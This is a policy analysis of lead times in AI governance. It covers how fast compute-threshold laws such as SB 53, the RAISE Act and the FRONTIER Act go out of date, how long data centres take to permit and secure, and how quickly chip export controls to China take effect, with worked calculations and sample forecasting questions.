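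Raising a fixed threshold helps only briefly. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only 17 to 20 months of growth, which is less than the time between the RAISE Act's introduction and the start of its duties.

A threshold can also become too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would in $t$ months take

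$$10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

After 24 months, this is about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023 and has a wide margin of error, but even at half that pace, a dangerous model would be well below the threshold within two years.

The thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses while it answers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. A law that ranked the two by training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

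Most of these laws address the problem by providing a way to adjust the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law. Under SB 53, a state department recommends updated definitions each year from January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce *increase* its thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Increasing the thresholds would address the growing number of covered models, but Congress would apparently have to act again to cover efficient models that fall below them.

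The bill adds financial tests for its heavier duties. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. This licensed private body would continually assess the developer's safety measures. Money is easier to count than computing operations, but the test also relies on a forecast that the worst risks will come from rich companies.

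Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting these bodies judge safety measures and for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute. This approach probably makes the law go out of date more slowly. It also adds to the lead time, because officials first have to write licensing rules and find organisations able to do the work.

### American proposals in early December 2026

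Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a first draft of federal AI legislation on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's most disputed part would have stopped states from applying their own rules for three years. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to more than one committee, where it remained in September.

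Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The updated bill sets a federal minimum for AI legislation, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

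On the same day, Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, give the government emergency authority over dangerous models and let states adopt stronger rules.

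| Proposal | Position | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, updated summary in November | Publication of the new text, then votes in both chambers |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | Publication and introduction of a text |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Reintroduction in the next Congress |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations to the governor | A bill, from January |
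| Select or joint committee on AI | Proposed | A vote to create it |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committees have to start over.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, the magazine *Reason* reported. A shorter bill with one ban would probably need less negotiation than the original, which would also create a new government department.

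Several Democrats want to change the procedure first. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports on a Senate proposal. The Center for American Progress argues for a committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) has called for a joint committee with power over legislation and oversight. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that her proposal is modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946.

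Such a committee could save months by replacing several separate reviews of the same bill, but setting it up also takes time. Congress created the atomic committee in a law that President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Setting up a committee to act faster is worthwhile only if enough time remains afterwards to pass the bills before the danger arrives.

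### Can a law arrive before recursive self-improvement?

By November 2026, some people in AI safety had given up on legislation because they expected recursive self-improvement too soon. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people thought it could happen as early as the following summer. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article's main argument, concedes that the prospects for federal law look grim if only a few months remain. But he thinks the chance of passing one is far from zero, because Congress can move fast when it wants to, and he considers the states more promising.

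The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Hashim and colleagues quote, also thinks that people underestimate how quickly Congress can act. She points out that giving up on legislation would leave only the plan of persuading AI companies to slow down by themselves, a plan she calls terrible. This is a good argument for trying to pass a law even at poor odds, but it doesn't show that the odds are good.

Suppose recursive self-improvement begins on 1 July 2027, seven months after 1 December 2026. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its minimum requirements and its licensing rules for verification organisations. If that period starts at enactment, the bill would have to become law by 2 January for the rules to be due in time, and the organisations would still need licences, staff and access to the companies. The new Under Secretary's office would also have to recruit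 people before it could write the rules. The Institute for Law & AI's analysis of the June draft mentions $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre, which suggests how much money the sponsors thought such work would need.

The same bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the risk continues. This power doesn't seem to depend on any of the rules with a 180-day deadline, so it could be usable soon after the president signs the bill. Officials would still have to recognise the risk, and the independent verifiers who are supposed to alert them might not exist yet.

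A verification system by the summer of 2027 therefore looks very unlikely, while an emergency power or a short ban is possible. Much of the dispute comes from treating a verification system and these quicker measures as the same thing. Existing law may not be a substitute for new laws, since technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the government has any legal mechanism for an industry-wide slowdown or pause.

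A more detailed optimistic case comes from a pseudonymous post, *Fresh Frier's Shortform* (2026). Fresh Frier gives about a 70% chance that governments will act in time over the next three years to avoid most short-term risks. Fresh Frier expects this to happen through a ban on recursive self-improvement in the new Congress's first continuing resolution, a temporary funding law that must pass to keep the government open. The EU similarly added its nudification ban to an amendment already under negotiation.

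The 70% can't be compared directly with the pessimists' view, because it combines the chance of a law, the date of the danger and the effectiveness of the response. A law passed in 2029 would be timely for a danger that came in 2030 but useless against one that came in 2027. Fresh Frier acknowledges making many assumptions, including that industry lobbying will be weak and that Trump won't block a funding bill over the ban. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, wrote on X that he didn't think Congress would ever act against the companies that fund its members.

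Lawmakers also have to define what they are banning. A commenter, davelaing, asked Fresh Frier whether the ban would cover only agents told to build better models, or also the everyday use of AI by researchers whose job is to improve them. A narrow ban could be easy to avoid by keeping a person nominally in charge. A broad ban would affect most of the work at a leading AI company, and because the share done by AI grows gradually, there is no obvious point at which it becomes illegal. A developer's blueprint discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the federal testing centre measure recursive self-improvement. Without an accepted measure, a quick law would have to rely on a rough substitute, such as a limit on the share of computing power that a company uses for research.

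Hashim is most hopeful about California. On 18 November, a report that Newsom had commissioned recommended giving the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. It also proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Hashim thinks a law could pass early in 2027, which is plausible because SB 53 already gives the state definitions and a reporting system to build on.

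An ordinary California statute enacted in the spring of 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless the legislature adds an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. An urgency clause may therefore matter more for protection in 2027 than whether the bill passes in March or August. A federal law could also override the state law. If Congress revived the pre-emption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, state duties might end before the replacement federal rules were ready.

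### International agreements

Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, estimated that the United States and China would need about four years to negotiate an agreement limiting dangerous training runs, starting when political elites are concerned enough to make extreme measures possible. Guest gave a 70% chance that an agreement would enter into force within another six months, and inspectors might need six months more before their first visit. On these figures, a forecast would have to look about five years beyond the point when elites become that concerned.

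One to two years for the negotiations is also defensible if governments first agree in principle and settle the details later. Some treaties have been faster still. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later. But that treaty only obliges countries to warn each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, took long negotiations and then more than four years to get from signature in January 1993 to entry into force in April 1997.

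An AI agreement that limits training would need inspections too, so the slower precedent is more relevant. Governments could shorten the wait by preparing the inspectorate before they have a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it much of its present work. With that preparation and quick negotiations, it seems possible for inspections to begin two to three years after both governments become alarmed. Anyone planning before then has to add the time until that happens.

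Fresh Frier expects an American ban to come first and then push Washington to negotiate with China. If so, the total lead time is the law's plus the treaty's.

### The horizons a legislator needs

Anyone starting to draft a law needs to know roughly when it will pass, when its duties will begin and when a first revision could take effect. The following dates are rough estimates, based on the cases above, for drafting that begins in January 2027.

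| Type of law | Passed | Duties begin | First revision could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ban added to a bill already moving | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| California statute without an urgency clause | Autumn 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Federal law with a new verification system | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| Comprehensive law on the EU model | 2030 | Late 2030 to 2034 | Depends on the stage |

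The federal row assumes a year to pass the law, six months to write the rules, and another six to license verifiers and complete the first assessments. The EU row makes revising the law look harder than it is, since the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act before its high-risk duties had begun.

The decision to start drafting depends on the chance that the danger arrives in the decision window, which is 12 to 24 months ahead for the California statute with yearly reviews and 24 to 36 months ahead for the federal law. The choice of thresholds and definitions depends on what AI will look like from the day the duties begin until a revision can apply. In these two rows, that period is the same as the decision window, but it would be longer if the legislature didn't expect to be able to amend the law later.

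Legislators can revise some details of a bill until the final vote. The final vote on the California statute comes only about three months before its duties start, so legislators can use a newer forecast to correct a threshold chosen in January. The basic design is harder to change that late. If forecasters expect training compute to become a poor guide by 2028, the drafters need to know at the start, when they can still choose a different test.

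### A question for the drafters

Suppose the California drafters are considering a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. They want to know whether models below it will become as capable as the ones that worry them now. In January 2027, they could ask:

*Will an AI model trained with no more than $10^{26}$ operations match the best public model of December 2026 by (a) 31 December 2027, (b) 30 June 2028 and (c) 31 December 2028?*

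The resolution criteria could read as follows:

- **Reference model.** The reference is the model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, as published on 31 December 2026.
- **Matching.** A model matches the reference if its central score on the index is at least as high. If Epoch AI recalculates the index, the recalculated score of the same reference model applies.
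- **Eligible models.** The developer must have released the model to the public or to paying customers by the date in question. Models used only inside a company do not count.
- **Training compute.** The total includes the original training run and all later training of the same model. It excludes computing spent on answering users and on producing training data with other models.
- **Evidence.** Epoch AI's central estimate of training compute decides. If it has published none, three reviewers named before the question opens decide by majority whether the total was more likely than not to be $10^{26}$ or less.
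- **Closing date.** The latest scores and compute estimates available on 31 March 2029 settle all three parts. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index by then, the reviewers use the benchmarks on which both models have results, and annul a part only if there are fewer than five.

The three answers are cumulative, so the drafters can subtract (a) from (c) to get the chance that the threshold fails during the law's first year. If (a) is high, the threshold will probably be out of date before the duties begin, and the law needs another test, such as measured abilities or research spending. If most of the probability falls in 2028, the drafters could keep the threshold and let a state agency lower it without a new vote.

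## How far ahead must forecasts for data centre permits and construction look?

A typical large data centre in the United States takes five to eight years from the start of planning to operation. The fastest documented one had chips running less than eight months after land clearing began. Developers settle a site's location, layout and much of its physical security before construction, so a forecast has to extend at least two to three years ahead to affect the design, and more than five to affect the location of a typical site.

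### From planning to running chips

Most of the lead time passes before construction starts. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts development at 5.3 years for "hyperscalers" (Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) and 8.4 years for other developers. The hyperscalers spend 3 of those years on preparation such as securing land, permits and power, and the others spend 5.7. The two groups' construction times differ much less, at 2.3 and 2.7 years.

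A permit can take days or years. The developer Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt (MW) gas plant for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and got approval six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In New Jersey, another developer has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its engines. If it has to apply for the stricter class of permit, getting that permit alone would take years.

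Grid connections are slow too. Companies typically ask for power within two years (Fortune, 2026). In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy said that connecting a large customer normally took three to four years and could now take seven (Axios, 2024). In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large customers, but the orders do not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026).

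New power plants wait in a separate queue, which matters to a data centre if the grid has no power to spare. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 data, summarised by the American Public Power Association, show a median of well over three years from a plant's request to a signed connection agreement, and over five years from request to commercial operation. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports shorter waits in the first half of 2026.

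Developers who generate their own power can avoid both queues, if they can get turbines. Cleanview reports delivery times of up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient type that most large gas plants use. In December 2024, Crusoe instead ordered ten turbines derived from aircraft engines, and five were in place by late September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Delivery times for this type have since grown as well.

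Building quickly was expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical data centre shell without chips. Problems with power and cooling also took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

The last stage is fitting out the building and installing chips. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to operation, or longer if power or cooling is late. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, and the first building, with about 50,000 chips, was running by late September.

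The following times start at land clearing. "IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Main power source | First stage running | Later stage running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Gas and grid | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Grid | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
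| Colossus 2, Memphis | Gas turbines in nearby Mississippi | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |

The dates for New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), and those for Colossus 2 from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the fastest documented project of this size, but it started with an existing building. So did Colossus 1, which is famous for being built in 122 days. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the company spent those days filling a disused appliance factory with chips.

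Comparing the eight months at Colossus 2 with BloombergNEF's 5.3 years would also be misleading, because the eight months start at land clearing, after most of the preparation. The closest comparison is with the 2.3 years that hyperscalers take for construction, although that figure covers a whole project rather than its first stage.

### What has to be settled before construction

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company can change passwords, access rights and monitoring software at any time, but protection against a foreign intelligence service also depends on the building: who supplied its parts, who worked on it, whether other tenants share it, whether its walls block electronic signals, and how much data can physically leave it.

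Some of this is very hard to add later. In 1985, American officials stopped work on a new embassy in Moscow because they had found Soviet listening devices inside its structure. They replaced the top two floors with four secure ones, and the building opened in 2000. Much of the delay came from arguments about what to do, so 15 years is a poor estimate of how long a similar fix would take at a data centre. But the case shows why security against a state has to cover the builders as well as the finished building.

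The time it takes to construct a new building gives a rough upper limit for a retrofit. A developer that already has land and power can construct a building like the first one at Abilene in about 16 months. A longer retrofit makes little sense unless the company can't do without the old building in the meantime.

Hardware to verify an international agreement is easier to postpone. Inspectors might want devices that record traffic between chips, or sealed equipment that shows whether a company is training a model or only answering users. Devices on network cables mainly need space and access in the building, but technicians would have to open every rack to install them inside the servers. The roughly 700 racks in one building at Abilene, each with 72 chips, took about three months to deliver and bring into service, so reworking them all might take a similar time.

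Epoch AI's cost model implies that each building holds about $2.7 billion of computing equipment. If that equipment has a useful life of five years, taking it out of service for three months wastes 5% of its value, or about $130 million. Companies could avoid most of this cost by adding the devices when they next replace the chips.

In practice, a finished data centre cannot be moved to another country. The host government decides who may inspect it and could seize it in a crisis. Authorities also have to set permit conditions early, because they lose most of their bargaining power once they approve a project.

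With yearly reviews, the decision window for a new hyperscaler site runs from month 64 to month 76. If the developer already has its permits and power, the window for a security design runs from month 28 to month 40. On a large campus, the next opportunity to change the design may come sooner. At Abilene, land clearing for the first two buildings began in May 2024 and construction of the next two began in March 2025, so a better design could have gone into the second pair after only nine or ten months.

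Considering only these windows underestimates the value of security, because theft remains a danger as long as valuable models are on the site. A forecast that ends when the site opens leaves out most of the years in which the protection would be useful.

### Construction as an early indicator

Forecasters can also use construction to predict how much computing power AI companies will have. Very large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment, generators and substations show up in satellite images. The sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation (GlobeSt, 2026), although forecasters had less warning of Colossus 2.

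Abilene shows how a power figure becomes an estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes six sources for the site's power, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW. Dividing that by 1.4, its usual allowance for cooling and other overheads at sites like this, gives 105 MW of IT power, close to the 103 MW the companies reported.

The building's chips each draw about 1.2 kilowatts. The rest of the server and the network equipment raise this by a factor of 1.74, so the number of chips is about

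$$\frac{103{,}000}{1.2 \times 1.74} \approx 49{,}300$$

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists about 50,400 chips per building. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as the common unit. One building therefore has the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s, and all eight buildings together have just over a million.

At peak, the whole site can perform about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second. A training run using the whole site at 30% of this rate would pass $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, in about two days. The owner may divide the site among many jobs, so a run could take longer.

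Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a factor of 1.4 corresponds to only about three and a half months of growth.

Completion dates are uncertain by a similar amount. Epoch AI estimated that the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle would be finished in March 2028, because their foundations were visible in May 2026 and earlier buildings had needed another 22 months from that stage. Similar reasoning gave too early a date at Abilene, where Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) moved the completion of the last two buildings from July to November 2026.

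The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is 1.8 times the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI gave for Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026. If the seven-month doubling continued, the record for computing capacity would grow more than fivefold over the same period. Either new chips will have to do about three times as much computation per watt, or growth at single sites will slow, or someone will soon start another project and build it as fast as Colossus 2. The last possibility is the indicator's main weakness, because satellite images can't reveal a project before work begins on the site.

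The database also covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It often does not show who will use a site. For example, OpenAI dropped its planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the capacity. Construction is therefore better evidence of how much computing power will exist than of which company will have it, and it does not show when a dangerous ability will appear.

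### What the existing forecasts cover

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). It asked how much total capacity the world's data centres of at least 100 MW would have in 2026, 2027 and 2030. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts (GW) and superforecasters predicted 86, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. LEAP also asked what share of American electricity AI would use in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expected 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

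The capacity forecasts date from late 2025 and are probably already too low. In July 2026, BloombergNEF predicted 118 GW by 2030 in the United States alone, 52% more than it had predicted the previous December. Its figure includes smaller data centres, so the comparison is not exact. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has also raised its forecast, and now expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it expected two years earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

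Such totals are useful to an official planning power lines, but an official reviewing a single application needs to know whether the developer will finish the site, when it will open and what it will contain. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data centre had announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects. LEAP's forecast years suit a permit issued in 2027, since the site would probably open in 2029 or 2030, but its questions don't cover individual sites. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) comes closer by forecasting the power needed to train the largest single models, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular campus will store model weights worth stealing.

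### Are permits too slow and too indirect?

A permit refused in December 2026 would hardly affect the computing power available in 2027, because the sites that will supply it are already running or under construction. If automated AI research arrives by then, refusing permits would be too slow a way to restrain it. Developers can also get around a refusal by building elsewhere. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

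The authorities that issue these permits are responsible for things other than AI safety. An office that issues air permits, for example, checks pollution and generally can't refuse a permit because a company protects its model weights badly. Giving it that power would take a new law, and the time needed to pass one would add to the lead time. Permitting does stop or delay some projects, as in New Jersey, but for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

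These are good objections to using permits to slow AI down, but weaker ones to using them to make sites more secure, because protection can still be valuable if it arrives after the first dangerous model. There are few enough sites for an authority to deal with each one individually, and a developer spending tens of billions of dollars can afford better security. The developer will care more about delay than expense, given what Crusoe was willing to pay for speed, so the authority should publish its requirements before developers finish their designs. Where permit law is too narrow, a government could attach security conditions to a benefit it is free to withhold, such as a tax reduction or a lease of public land.

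### A question for a permitting authority

Suppose a state has to decide in March 2027 whether a proposed campus must be able to resist theft by a foreign intelligence service. Construction would start in June 2027 and end in autumn 2029. The extra cost is worthwhile only if the campus is likely to hold the weights of a leading model, so the state could ask:

*If the campus is operating, will it hold the weights of a leading AI model on (a) 31 December 2029, (b) 31 December 2030 and (c) 31 December 2031?*

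The resolution criteria could read as follows:

- **Campus.** The campus includes every building on the land named in the permit application, whoever owns or rents it.
- **Operating.** At least 100 MW of IT power must be in use on the date in question. Otherwise that part of the question is annulled.
- **Leading model.** A model counts if it ranked among the five highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index at any time in the previous 12 months. An unreleased model counts if its developer's own tests show it to be at least as capable as one of those five.
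- **Holding the weights.** A complete, usable copy must have been on the campus for at least 30 days in the previous 12 months, for training or for answering users. An encrypted backup does not count if its key is kept elsewhere.
- **Evidence.** The permit obliges the operator to give the state auditor a confidential declaration each January. The auditor may inspect the site and publishes only "yes", "no" or "not operating".
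- **Missing declaration.** If the auditor has published no answer by 30 June, three reviewers named before the question opens decide by majority from public evidence.

The three probabilities are not cumulative, because a company can move its models elsewhere. If (a) is high, the state should require full protection from the start. If (a) is low and (c) is high, it could at first require only the measures that are hard to add later, such as vetted builders, shielded walls and space for inspection equipment, and postpone server protections until the operator first replaces its chips.

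## How far ahead must forecasts for chip export controls look?

The American government can impose a chip export control within days, but the control takes one to two years to substantially affect another country's installed computing power. A forecast for such a decision has to look at least that far ahead, and about four years ahead to account for chips that country makes itself. Forecasters also have to estimate how long the control will last, because the government has dropped several recent ones within months.

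### Writing the rule

Export controls avoid most of the steps that make passing a law slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes them under a 2018 law that exempts it from the usual public consultation and waiting period. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (McGuire, *China’s AI Chip Deficit*). The formal rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect 38 days later.

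| Rule | Time from announcement to effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Up to two weeks | BIS tightened them a year later |
| Tightened controls, October 2023 | One month | BIS has amended them several times |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 4 to 12 months | Commerce abandoned it after four months |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | None | The government lifted it in July 2025 |
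| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | None | BIS suspended it after six weeks |
| Permission to sell the H200, December 2025 | 38 days | In force |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Under a week | In force |

Noticing a gap and deciding to close it can take much longer than publishing a rule. The October 2023 package closed loopholes that had been open for a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another gap stayed open for four years, during which Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could generally rent them in data centres abroad.

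The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers these rentals by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

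BIS released this rule about a week after Nvidia opened an investigation connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of smuggling chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Officials must have started writing it well before that week, since the law firm Wiley described it as "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A scandal can get a rule published quickly if a draft is already finished.

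### Limiting computing power

Export controls block new sales but leave buyers with the stock they already own. Before America restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign suppliers. AI chips need this memory to read data fast enough. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips and expects it to run out in 2026. The control would therefore take up to two years to have its full effect on Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

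Finished chips last longer. Companies have kept using older generations to train leading models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress.

Smuggling weakens a control further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered.

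Prosecutors usually bring charges after smuggled chips have arrived. In the largest American case, they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026, alleging that servers worth $510 million had reached China in April and May 2025, as Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to charges over an alleged smuggling operation. Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, imported 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of them, but later said it had identified substantially all of them.

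Rented computing power is even harder to count. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese companies rent from them, and apparently don't tell the American government either, so the total is unknown.

A rule can affect new deliveries within weeks. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), by 4 December 2026 Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had paused loans for related projects. The chips already in those countries keep running, at least until the February deadline.

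### Reversing the rule

Officials can use the same discretion to issue a rule quickly or to withdraw it quickly. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Biden administration issued it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, as Pillsbury records. BIS never enforced the rule but did not formally remove it until November 2026.

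Other reversals were part of bargaining with China. The Affiliates Rule extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. After six weeks, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

Lifting a control does not necessarily restore trade. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. H200 sales have also been slow. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, eleven months after the announcement that sales would be allowed.

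Lifting an export control too early is harder to undo than imposing one too early, because officials can't recall the chips that companies sell before they restore the control. If officials impose a control too early, they can lift it, though the seller loses some business for good.

### If all foreign chips stopped today

Suppose that from 1 January 2027 no foreign AI chips reach China, either legally or through smuggling. The effect on China's share of AI computing power depends on four estimates, all in H100-equivalents:

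- **World total.** Epoch AI put the 660,000 smuggled at about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of 22 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth in new computing power of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies added about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 55 million.
- **World growth.** Assume that additions double every year from now on. This is slower than the recent trend but close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, from 23 million in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028.
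- **China's share.** About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is 5.5 million of the 55 million. Assume that, without a stop, China would also get 10% of all new chips.
- **China's own production.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026, about 1 million in 2028 with only Chinese memory, and 12 to 18 million in 2030 on optimistic assumptions. Other Chinese designers get about a third of the memory, so the national figures are almost half as high again: roughly 1.4 million in 2027, 1.5 million in 2028, 6 million in 2029 and 22 million in 2030.

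After one year, China's share of installed computing power would be

$$\frac{5.5 + 1.4}{55 + 66} \approx 5.7\%$$

The table gives the other years in the same way, and adds a case in which half of the foreign chips still get through.

| China's share | Without a stop | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, complete stop | 10% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Installed chips, complete stop | 10% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
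| New chips, half get through | 10% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Installed chips, half get through | 10% | 8% | 7% | 7% |

A complete stop works quickly because most of the chips the world will have in two years don't exist yet. After one year, China would have 43% less computing power than without the stop, and after two years it would have two thirds less. Its stock would still grow in the first year, from 5.5 million to 6.9 million.

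The four-year figures are the least certain. If Chinese production stayed at its 2028 level, China's share of new chips in 2030 would be 0.3% instead of 4%. The 10% starting share is also uncertain because it is an average since 2022. If China's share of new chips was already lower in 2026, a stop would have less effect.

Ending only the legal sales would have little effect at present. An H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the 40,000 sold under the new policy were about 0.1% of the computing power added in 2026. The policy allows many more sales, up to half the number of H200s shipped to American customers, but Beijing would have to let companies buy them.

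How long the stop lasts matters just as much. If it lasted a year and China then received 10% of new chips again, China's installed share would be back at 8% by the end of the second year.

### Short and long timelines

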